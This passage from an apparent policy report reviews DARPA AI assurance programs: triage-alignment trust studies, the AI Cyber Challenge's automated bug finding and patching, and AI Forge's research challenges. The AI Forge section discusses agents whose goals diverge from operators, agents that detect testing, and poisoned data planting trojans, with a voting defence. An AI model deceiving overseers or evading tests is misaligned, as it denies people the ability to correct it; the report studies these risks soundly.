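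For the next study, the researchers added a standard injury-severity score for each patient and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but not reliably for quality of life. The team then reanalyzed the same data using a new way to estimate profiles, based on the choices of a larger group, and alignment predicted both outcomes for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but changing a measure after a disappointing result gives researchers an extra chance to find a pattern by luck, so only new data could settle the question.

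McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, reported a larger test by the evaluation team. It had 64 military medical participants, mostly combat medics, and covered four attributes:

- whether to favor patients who were not to blame for the situation
- whether to favor members of one's own unit
- how much to protect oneself
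- whether to search for more casualties or stay with current ones

Each participant saw decisions from a closely matched algorithm, a badly matched one and a baseline with no profile. Alignment had a correlation of about 0.22 with trust, so it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings. The evaluators chose very good and very bad matches, which tends to make a correlation larger than it would be for algorithms picked at random.

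When participants had to delegate to either the matched algorithm or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. Kitware gives 85 percent as the program's target for the second phase, up from 60 percent in the first. But both options were algorithms, so the figure doesn't show what share of their decisions, if any, medics would hand over to one. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) blurs this distinction by describing the target as a share of human decisions delegated to AI.

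The finding is useful because it suggests that answers to a set of probes can identify an algorithm whose decisions a medic will accept, even if people naturally approve of decisions they would have made themselves.

Hiding the source lets the researchers study similarity separately from people's attitudes toward machines. In a real emergency, though, medics would know they were handing a patient to software. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people may be especially reluctant to delegate decisions with moral consequences. DARPA originally planned to include a human professional among the hidden decision-makers, but McVay and colleagues don't report a comparison with one.

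Britain's defense laboratory, Dstl, repeated the exercise at two military sites in October 2025, using DARPA's methods. Participants learned only afterward that they had been judging an AI. Dstl's March 2026 account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, does not include results.

### Is the trust deserved?

People also trust algorithms for reasons other than similarity. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who thought an AI was more accurate were much more likely to delegate grammar, travel and image questions to it. Those questions have right answers, unlike hard triage decisions, so the result may not fully apply to triage. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* found that people considered automated systems unbiased more often than they did humans. An algorithm that copies a medic's preference for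 his own unit loses that advantage.

In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) contrasted the program's focus on human attributes with the usual focus on technical measures such as error rates. Triage needs both, and *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates them by asking a model for a patient's chance of needing emergency care in one query and for a recommendation in another. Some of the recommendation queries also state how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral.

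Suppose a nurse considers a missed emergency nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. She should refer any patient whose chance of needing emergency care is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. A model that weighs the two errors exactly as she does will still send an emergency patient home if it estimates his chance at 5 percent when it is really 20 percent. A test of whether the model shares her priorities might not catch this mistake.

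DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) states the goal as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The delegation test measures only whether people are willing to trust a system, and as with Explainable AI, they can trust it more than it deserves. Participants' ratings may not predict what they would do on the job either, since *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes that the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on a system.

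### Whose values, and whose mistakes?

In the program's experiments, the algorithm is modeled on the medic who might delegate to it, but in Dstl's account of how the technology could save lives, it is modeled on an experienced medic whose principles guide less experienced ones. If people trust algorithms that resemble them, a beginner may prefer one that decides like a beginner to one modeled on the expert. Neither approach involves asking patients what they would want, although McVay and colleagues mention "patient advocate" tools as a possible use.

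Some of the measured preferences would also be dangerous to copy. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. Dstl asked about loyalty to one's own side only where injuries were comparable, which avoids the clearest conflict with this rule. The model in the thief example, however, treated the less injured person first.

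Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that personalization could amplify a medic's biases, for instance by giving patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They say such a system should supplement standard medical rules and never override them. That would help, but the rules don't settle the hardest cases, which are the ones the program was created for. Software modeled on a biased medic could also spread his bias beyond the patients he sees to every aid station that uses it.

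It is also unclear how far a profile applies beyond the scenarios used to measure it. Cohn and colleagues assume that attributes are stable. In their example, a medic who wants to save the most lives turns to the most critical patients once enough others are safe, and they treat this as the same value expressed in a new situation. That may be right, but almost any change in behavior could be explained this way, which makes the theory hard to disprove. Some physicians doubt that numbers can capture triage. One in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* said that parts of it are not "necessarily quantifiable".

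McVay and colleagues responded to this concern with a virtual-reality test in which medics moved freely among casualties. Profiles from the earlier probes predicted behavior such as the order of treatment and evacuation decisions. The team didn't publish the size of these effects. Virtual reality is closer to a real emergency than a written question, but it still lacks much of the fear and exhaustion.

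### The difference from aligning general-purpose models

Companies commonly train general-purpose models on many people's ratings of answers, which pushes the models toward average preferences. In the Moment instead tries to make one model adjustable to different people. *From Talk to Triage*, by researchers from the program, argues that this approach is better than looking for universal values because the right values depend on the user and the task.

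Being able to adjust a model is useful when reasonable people disagree, but it doesn't determine whose instructions the model should follow. Hu and colleagues warn that malicious users could use similar methods to steer a model toward their own ends. *When Disagreement Matters* argues that in national security the outcome also depends on contracts, on whether outsiders can verify evidence, and on whether disputes reach a forum with authority.

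The program's algorithms also face a much narrower problem than a general-purpose model does. They choose from a short list of options, and researchers can compare each choice with a known profile. A general-purpose agent can form its own plans, including ones that the researchers' probes don't include.

### Can anyone measure how hard a decision is ethically?

DARPA's ASIMOV program starts from the situation instead of the person. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a particular system is to handle it. For example, flying blood across an empty desert is probably easier ethically than choosing where to land it in a crowded refugee camp. A commander might accept the same drone for the desert flight and reject it for the camp.

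DARPA issued its call for proposals in January 2024 and by December had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One team, described in Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025), includes the University of New South Wales. Another contractor, CoVar, received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. The program also aims to create an "ethical autonomy language" that testers could use to describe how difficult a scenario is.

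In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the intended benchmarks to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to rate a technology's maturity. Engineers can check such a rating by asking whether the device has worked in a laboratory or in the field, but there is no equally obvious way to check a rating of ethical difficulty. Testers could measure how much experts disagree about a scenario, as In the Moment does, but experts can agree because they all overlook the same thing.

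ASIMOV was planned to last 24 months, so it should be at or near its end by December 2026. Public accounts of the program describe its aims and contracts but give no scores for any real system.

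## What did the AI Cyber Challenge achieve?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed that software can find and repair many security flaws in real programs without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The teams have since found more than a hundred flaws that nobody planted. But outsiders have had trouble running the systems, and by 2026 general-purpose AI models could do much of the same work.

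The contest used AI to secure ordinary software, whereas GARD and TrojAI tried to make AI systems themselves harder to attack. On the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Jeff Diecks described the contest as "AI for security", as opposed to "security for AI". AI companies benefit only indirectly, because their products also run on ordinary software.

### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to real code

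A cyber reasoning system is software that finds security flaws, proves they exist and repairs them by itself. The idea comes from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which such systems attacked one another's programs and defended their own. The organizers wrote those programs for the contest, to run on a special operating system. The AI Cyber Challenge dropped the attacks and used real open-source projects written in C and Java, such as curl, which transfers data over the internet. Its teams could use large language models, which the earlier contestants didn't have.

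DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023. ARPA-H, the health research agency, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and getting the technology into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated access to their models, and Microsoft donated cloud computing for the semifinal.

The semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the USENIX Security conference, gives the fullest account of the final. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not intervene. Some of the study's researchers had organized the contest or competed in it, and several work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. This gave them unusually good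 data but also a stake in how the contest looks.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

Suppose a program opens image files that begin with the picture's width. The programmer set aside enough memory for a row of 1,000 pixels and forgot to check the width in the file. If the width is 5,000, the program writes past the end of that memory and overwrites whatever is next to it. The program may crash, but an attacker who chooses the extra data carefully might take control of the computer.

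Security researchers often find such flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Engineers also build checks called sanitizers into the program to stop it as soon as it misuses memory.

Random changes work badly on a program with strict input requirements. If the program accepts only files containing a particular four-byte code, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) tries. At 1,000 tries a second, that takes 50 days on average. Fuzzers have shortcuts for fixed codes. Compressed data is harder, because a random change usually makes the file unreadable, and the program stops before it reaches the flaw.

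A language model can read the code that opens a file and work out what a valid file looks like. Teams generally had the model write a short Python program to build such a file, and the fuzzer then altered the file. Five of the seven teams also had models look for suspicious code and write an input that would make the program crash. An input that failed could still help, since the fuzzer might alter one that came close until it caused a crash.

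An input that reliably triggers a flaw is called a proof of vulnerability. Once a system had one, it gave a language model the crash report and asked for a patch. It then rebuilt the program with the patch and checked that the input no longer caused a crash. Most systems also ran the project's own tests to see whether the patch had broken something else. If a check failed, the model received the error and tried again.

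A bad patch can pass all these checks. In the image example, a model might make the program reject every file wider than 1,000 pixels. The crash would disappear, but users could no longer open those files, and the project's tests would miss the problem if none of them used an image that wide.

### Why patches earned the most points

Proving that a flaw existed earned up to 2 points, and patching it earned up to 6. Teams could earn up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from another security tool was real. They could also link everything they had on one flaw in a single report, which earned up to 7 points, but they lost points if any link was wrong.

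DARPA (2025) gave patches three times the weight of proofs to favor systems that fix flaws over systems that only report them. Maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, already receive more reports than they can handle. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how curl stopped offering rewards for reporting flaws after AI-written reports swamped its reviewers. In the competition, a patch had to stop every known proof of the flaw, including those from rival teams.

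Points for proofs, patches and verdicts on warnings shrank with time. The share a team kept was

0.5 + (time remaining) ÷ (2 × total time).

A patch submitted 3 hours into a 12-hour task therefore earned 6 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 5.25 points. The organizers also multiplied each task's score by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6 percent.

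The organizers kept this penalty light so that teams would try new techniques, but a maintainer might be less forgiving of inaccurate patches. The security company Theori came third even though only 32 percent of its counted patches were accurate. Some of its inaccurate patches may have been redundant rather than wrong, because the scoring treated surplus patches for the same flaw as inaccurate.

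### How many flaws did the systems find?

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63. The number of flaws found and the number patched stayed the same, so the percentages rose.

| | Semifinal | Final, as first announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

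The systems patched 68 percent of the 63 planted flaws and 80 percent of those they found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) incorrectly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found.

Better systems account for only part of the large improvement since the semifinal. The final also used different projects and gave teams more freedom in how they ran their software. In the semifinal, teams could get credit for patching a flaw only if they had first found it themselves.

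The systems also found real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, while Zhang and colleagues count 25. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports 27 candidates and says outside engineers reproduced all of them. The counts probably differ because checking continued after the contest. Many of these flaws were minor. Of the 25 that Zhang and colleagues list, 14 make a Java program run out of memory or stack space, which usually halts the program without giving an attacker control. Some projects didn't consider such crashes security problems, and others had already fixed theirs.

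### What did each flaw cost?

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because one flaw could account for several tasks. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a slide deck by Carney, the contest's program manager, defines a task as any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle.

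The slides give total spending on computing and language models as about $359,000, which at $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after excluding duplicates, and some of those were wrong, so the $152 average almost certainly includes repeated submissions about the same flaws.

The same $359,000 works out to roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws that the systems found, or $8,300 for each one patched. These figures overstate what a single team would pay per flaw, because several teams found the same flaws. Counting each team's finds separately, the teams produced about 200 accurate proofs, including some of real rather than planted flaws, at about $1,800 each. None of these figures includes the teams' salaries or the more than $29 million in prizes.

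### Reliable software beat clever software

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with almost 80 percent more points than the runner-up. The team also spent the most.

| Team | Total score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $39,600 |
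| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $7,800 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ranking mainly to stability and accuracy. The organizers released tasks in seven phases. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped working after the third and fourth phases, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring until the end. The 42-b3yond-6ug system earned the second-most points for proofs, then lost most of its potential patch points to a bug in the code that submitted patches. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Theori would have finished second without its accuracy penalty.

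Some of the obstacles had little to do with AI. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has almost five million lines of code, and building it for testing produced about 21 gigabytes of files. These files could fill a system's disk or memory.

To judge how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tried simple methods on the same 63 flaws. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, found 34. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have stricter formats. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, and the researchers credit most of this gain to language models. For 15 of the 22, the systems had to examine only a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search.

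Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, fixed 33 of the flaws using a model from early 2025, and a simple agent built for patching fixed 31. Between them, they fixed 36 different flaws. The contest systems fixed 16 flaws that neither tool did, but failed to fix nine that at least one of the two tools fixed.

The simple methods had big advantages, however. The fuzzer ran only on the parts of each project that contained planted flaws, and the patching tools received a working proof for each flaw. Neither had to run unattended for six days or divide its time among dozens of tasks. Still, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore tested engineering at least as much as new research, which is reasonable if the goal is a tool that can run unattended.

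Producing correct patches remained difficult. Zhang and colleagues had reviewers read Claude Code's patches by hand, and 38 percent of those that had passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit without fixing the cause of the loop. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colors along edges. Team Atlanta's patch accuracy was 84 percent under the contest's rules.

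### The systems in use

All seven teams released their code, as the rules required. DARPA offered another $1.4 million to teams that found and fixed flaws in important real software, up to $10,000 per project. According to Cybersecurity Dive, by the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and DARPA had paid $830,000.

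The teams have continued to look for flaws. The Fuzzing Brain team has found 62 in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36 when Woeste wrote. Team Atlanta has found 25 flaws and 42-b3yond-6ug has found 22. Some of the three teams' flaws may be among the 83.

Other people have found the systems much harder to use. Chin and colleagues, mostly from Georgia Tech, examined all seven about six months after the final and called them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The code depended on the contest's cloud service, which the organizers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Four teams had released a simpler version or instructions for running their system locally, but nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching tool.

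Chin and colleagues built a common framework, OSS-CRS, to solve this. They moved parts of Team Atlanta's system onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. OpenSSF now hosts the framework, along with Fuzzing Brain's system, and runs a working group where the former competitors share results. The group has learned that maintainers dislike receiving unannounced patches from AI systems and would rather get a report that explains the problem, with a suggested patch attached.

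Human review is also still necessary. Diecks (2026) reported in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the OSS-CRS team read 630 AI-written patches and found that 20 to 40 percent were wrong despite passing all the automatic tests.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the technology. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" such organizations. Some companies didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with the Department of Health and Human Services, helping to fix many flaws in medical devices. But it had to build a new system because the devices' software comes as machine code, while the contest had provided readable source code.

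DARPA remains a customer. In September, the agency chose Theori's commercial tool, Xint, to examine messaging apps that the military uses, according to a company press release, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026).

### Models that need less help

The contest's teams built elaborate systems around the language models of 2025, but even then a model could sometimes find a serious flaw with very little help. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model, and no other tools, to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux that an attacker could reach over a network.

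Newer models are much stronger. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find unknown flaws in open-source projects and write working attacks on them. Anthropic restricted access to the model, but *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) noted in May that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a generally available model comparable.

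The largest result came in November. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run that found 948 flaws in the core of Linux, each of which could let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. OpenAI's agents wrote patches for all 948. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reported that the agents also built working attacks for the flaws at about $1,280 per flaw.

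OpenAI's figure covers only the cost of using the model, so it is not directly comparable to the contest's $6,600. The contest teams spent $82,000 on language models, or about $1,500 per planted flaw found. On that basis the costs are similar, though OpenAI's agents did harder work, because producing a working attack takes much more effort than causing a crash.

OpenAI also built a special system for this run, with some agents searching for flaws and others checking the results. Stronger models still need surrounding software. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argues that small, cheap models are good enough for much of the searching, and that the value lies in choosing targets, checking results and earning maintainers' trust. AISLE has a commercial interest in this view, but the contest's results are consistent with it. Former competitors also say that their tools cost less to run than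 the big companies' models, and that a customer might spend $50,000 or more on those models and get little of use.

### Do the tools help attackers more?

Anyone can download the contest's code, so criminals could also use the systems to find flaws. Zhang and colleagues defend the release on the grounds that the systems repair flaws as well as find them. Once users install a fix, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw. Maintainers can also use the systems to check each change before releasing it, when attackers may not have seen it yet.

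The defenders' advantage depends on who uses the tools first. If a maintainer runs a system and fixes everything it finds, an attacker who later runs the same system will probably find little, but if the maintainer never runs it, the attacker can use everything it finds. Even in the contest, the systems found 11 planted flaws that none of them patched. An attacker could use such flaws immediately, while the maintainer would need a person to fix them.

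Attackers also don't need to write correct patches, which is the hardest part of the technology. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models from the first half of 2026 on six serious flaws. Few of either model's patches closed every known line of attack without changing how the program behaved. The researchers chose complex flaws and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so the models would probably do better on routine flaws.

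Repairs can lag far behind discovery. When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly on the Linux flaws it found. *Patch the Planet* describes a program OpenAI has started that pairs security engineers with open-source projects to check and fix flaws.

The contest's code probably adds little to what attackers can already do, because it is hard to run and general-purpose models have become very capable. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. But Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that the danger comes from a model combined with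 its tools. If so, a framework that makes the contest's systems easier to run also makes them somewhat more useful to attackers.

The clearest case so far is Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux versions going back to 2017 that Theori, a former competitor, found with its Xint tool. Theori reported it privately in March 2026 and published it on April 29 with code that demonstrated an attack. The major Linux distributions had already issued patches, according to CyberScoop's *'Copy Fail' is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*. Within days, hundreds of variations on the attack code had appeared and attackers were exploiting the flaw, which they could do without Xint because Theori had published the result.

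The damage may have been small. Attackers needed some access to a computer before they could use the flaw, and SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had seen only limited attacks, mostly by people trying out the published code. The government's cybersecurity agency urged federal agencies to install the patch within two weeks. A hospital or power company with customized equipment may take much longer, and some of its devices may be impossible to patch.

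## What does AI Forge do differently?

AI Forge pays universities for research projects lasting up to a year, and the companies that build the most capable AI models help choose the problems. In DARPA's earlier assurance programs, teams usually had several years, and those companies had at most a supporting role. By early December 2026, nobody had announced an AI Forge award, so only the program's design could be judged.

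### From the White House to a forum

AI Forge began with an instruction from the White House, whereas DARPA programs usually begin with a program manager's idea. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "technology development program led by DARPA" on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, and DARPA quotes this instruction in its first report on the program's research challenges. The plan named two partners, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office at NIST that tests AI models. A month earlier, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) had proposed federal research in the same area, partly so that other countries would adopt American AI.

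The testing office may be a less steady partner than AI Forge's planners expected. It has had three names in three years. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the office's senior officials would soon leave for the White House.

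In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop for eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research challenges, which DARPA published on June 1 along with a request for universities to describe what they could do. Nearly 130 responded within three weeks.

### How a team gets a project

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the forum that connects the universities, companies and agencies. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that hosts the forum, describes the process. Riverside posts a call for ideas, and each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. A governing council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-leader, invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each one. The winning teams work for twelve months and demonstrate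 their results to the council.

| Step | Ordinary DARPA program | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the problem | A program manager persuades the director | Companies and agencies agree on a list, which DARPA revises every six months |
| Who can lead a team | Often universities, companies or laboratories | US universities and military academies |
| Applying | Short abstract, then a full proposal | Five-page abstract, then a pitch |
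| Choosing teams | Program manager | Governing council |
| Signing the contract | DARPA | Riverside Research |
| Length | Three to five years on average, in phases | Up to one year |
| Checking results | Usually a separate evaluator | Demonstration to the council |

An ordinary program can also move quickly at first. DARPA published its call for *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a program from the same office, on June 10, with abstracts due on June 30 and full proposals on August 25. Pitch days aren't unique to AI Forge either. DARPA's *Pitch Day* describes one that another office planned for November 2026, also for short projects.

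The companies' role is more unusual. According to the program manager's talk, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), they supply computing, credits for using their models, and staff to work with the teams. In return they get intellectual property, early versions of software, access to potential recruits, and help with security clearances for their facilities. Teams should normally release their results under an open-source license, which would let outsiders use them too.

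### The first fifteen challenges

DARPA's first report lists 15 challenges in three groups of five. The interpretability challenges include tracing failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, explaining the plans of AI agents, and automating explanations without producing ones that are fluent but false. Another is how people can check scientific results from an AI system that knows more than they do.

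The first interpretability challenge is to produce explanations that predict failures. Suppose the supply truck brakes at a long shadow. A saliency map might show that the shadow mattered. Researchers seeking a causal explanation would find the internal feature that responds to shadows, switch it off and see whether the truck still braked at them. They would then use the explanation to predict something new, such as more false stops late in the afternoon, and check the prediction on further drives. If the stops didn't increase, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

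MIT's work on "tree" neurons did the first part for image generators in 2018. DARPA wants methods that work on much larger models and keep working when conditions change. That is a demanding goal, since Anthropic's 2025 method often fell short.

The challenges in the control group aim to make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. They range from how developers build a model to how people supervise it in use. One is to develop evaluations that predict how an agent will behave after deployment, because scores on today's fixed benchmarks predict this poorly. DARPA wants testers to change the agent's surroundings during a task. If the agent plans deliveries, for example, testers might close a road halfway through or supply two conflicting reports about a bridge.

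Rare disasters are harder to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, testers would need about 300,000 realistic runs without a failure, and the agent might still detect that it was being tested. DARPA therefore plans to use evaluation as one part of an assurance case, alongside interpretability, monitoring and limits on what the agent can do.

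The robustness group covers attackers who adapt, teams of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members, systems that keep learning while in use, common benchmarks, and poisoned training data. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that data from the whole internet is clean, so it wants training methods that limit the harm a few bad documents can do.

One known approach is to split the documents into groups, train a separate model on each group and let the models vote. A poisoned document then affects only one model. If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, an attacker with m documents cannot change the result as long as

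a − b > 2m,

because each document can at most move one vote from the leader to the runner-up. To guarantee an answer against the 250 or so documents that can plant a simple trojan, engineers would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 models, each trained on a tiny share of the data. This may be practical for small classifiers, but a frontier model trained on so little data would lose much of its ability. AI Forge's teams would have to find something cheaper.

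### What changed in the second cycle

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that by late November DARPA had cut the list from fifteen challenges to nine and added a fourth group, AI assurance. The new group takes over the question of how to check scientific results that exceed human expertise. It also covers how to keep the evidence for trusting a system up to date as conditions change, which was the central idea of Assured Autonomy nine years earlier.

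DARPA also gave the control group a challenge about AI systems that do research and development themselves. In the first report, automated science came up within the control group only as an example of where people might need protection. Marge's August talk may help explain the change. One of his slides labeled Anthropic and OpenAI models released in February 2026 "recursive self-improvement". If AI systems help build their successors, a fault in one could affect the next before anyone notices.

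### No announced awards

GovSignals listed the first cycle as closed by late August, with 129 participating institutions and no active projects. In late October, DARPA still said it "will establish" the forum. No awards or award amounts were public by early December. The council may have chosen teams without announcing them, and early awards could be harder to spot because universities sign with Riverside rather than DARPA.

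DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request to universities, lists funding of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" per project, with several awards expected each year. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including overhead but not computing. Ten projects at that cap would cost $15 million, less than 5 percent of what DARPA was expected to spend on AI research in fiscal 2025.

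### Whose safety problem is it?

AI Forge addresses agents whose "learned goals diverge from operator intent", a problem that DARPA's earlier assurance programs left out. DARPA describes these agents in the first report and wants tests that probe for deception. On LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, the post *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* calls the program "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military use.

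DARPA also wants "American AI dominance" to rest on secure and reliable systems, and it expects the research to speed up adoption by companies and agencies. In NSF's announcement, Erwin Gianchandani, the official responsible for NSF's part, said the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". DARPA holds that the military benefits of systems that keep learning outweigh the risks. A safety researcher might first ask whether the military should use such systems at all, but a team that accepts this challenge would work on how to secure them.

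Better control methods could stop a model from pursuing a goal its operator never wanted, but they would also serve an operator with a bad goal and do nothing to stop that operator.

The companies know their models best, and their advice could keep universities from working on problems that no longer matter. But they also have an obvious interest in tests that their products can pass, and DARPA advertises the program to them as a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. The council's final say over projects offers some protection.

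DARPA justifies the public money by saying that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for an agent that must keep secrets at different classification levels separate, but less so for interpretability, where Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have teams.

### Is one year long enough?

A year is a short time for a university project. A professor may have to hire people, and foreign participants need government approval to take part in the pitch phase. Only citizens and permanent residents can lead a project. If overhead adds half to the direct costs, $1.5 million leaves $1 million for salaries, tuition and travel, enough for perhaps eight or nine people. A doctoral student who joins will need other funding for most of the degree.

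AI Forge's annual budget for a team is similar to what Explainable AI planned to pay each of its main teams, but Explainable AI planned to fund them for four years rather than one. That gave Oregon State time to rethink its approach when its first explanations worked poorly. An AI Forge team with similarly poor early results would have to compete for more money, and by the end of its year DARPA would have revised the list of challenges about twice. Quick demonstrations also favor work that presents well. Marge's plan includes shared testing infrastructure, but the published steps don't include a blind test like TrojAI's.

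Marge contrasts AI Forge's six-month cycles with "multi-year, rigid" government procurement. BENGAL's late start supports his criticism. Short projects also limit the loss when an idea fails, and a good team can apply again.

Access to models could matter more than time or money. The TrojAI and BENGAL teams worked mostly with small or older models. A university with enough credits could run thousands of trials on a current frontier model, which would make a year's work on evaluation or adaptive attacks much more useful. AI companies can afford to provide those credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had committed that sum to a federal effort to use AI in science. DARPA has set no limit on computing per AI Forge project, but each team has to justify its estimate.

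Credits may not be enough for interpretability research. They normally let researchers send a model questions and read its answers, but a causal study also needs to observe and change the model's internal activity. The first cycle provides models and computing through the cloud, and DARPA hasn't said whether companies will give researchers access to the internals of their best models. If they don't, universities will have to do that work on open models and hope the findings also apply to the companies' models.

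## How much of the research is still in use?

Most of the software from DARPA's and IARPA's finished AI assurance programs is still available, but few of the tools have many public users. The two most successful products, a library of attacks on AI models and a yearly verification contest, began outside the programs. Frontier AI companies used their own money or philanthropic grants to develop most of the safety methods they rely on in 2026.

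### Signs of use that anyone can check

An agency can hand over a program's results without anyone using them afterward. Better signs of lasting value are that:

- the software still gets new releases and downloads
- outside researchers use the datasets or enter the contests
- frontier companies use the methods in their papers or system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks
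- a government buyer, a standards body or a software vendor has adopted the result
- people the program paid still work on related problems.

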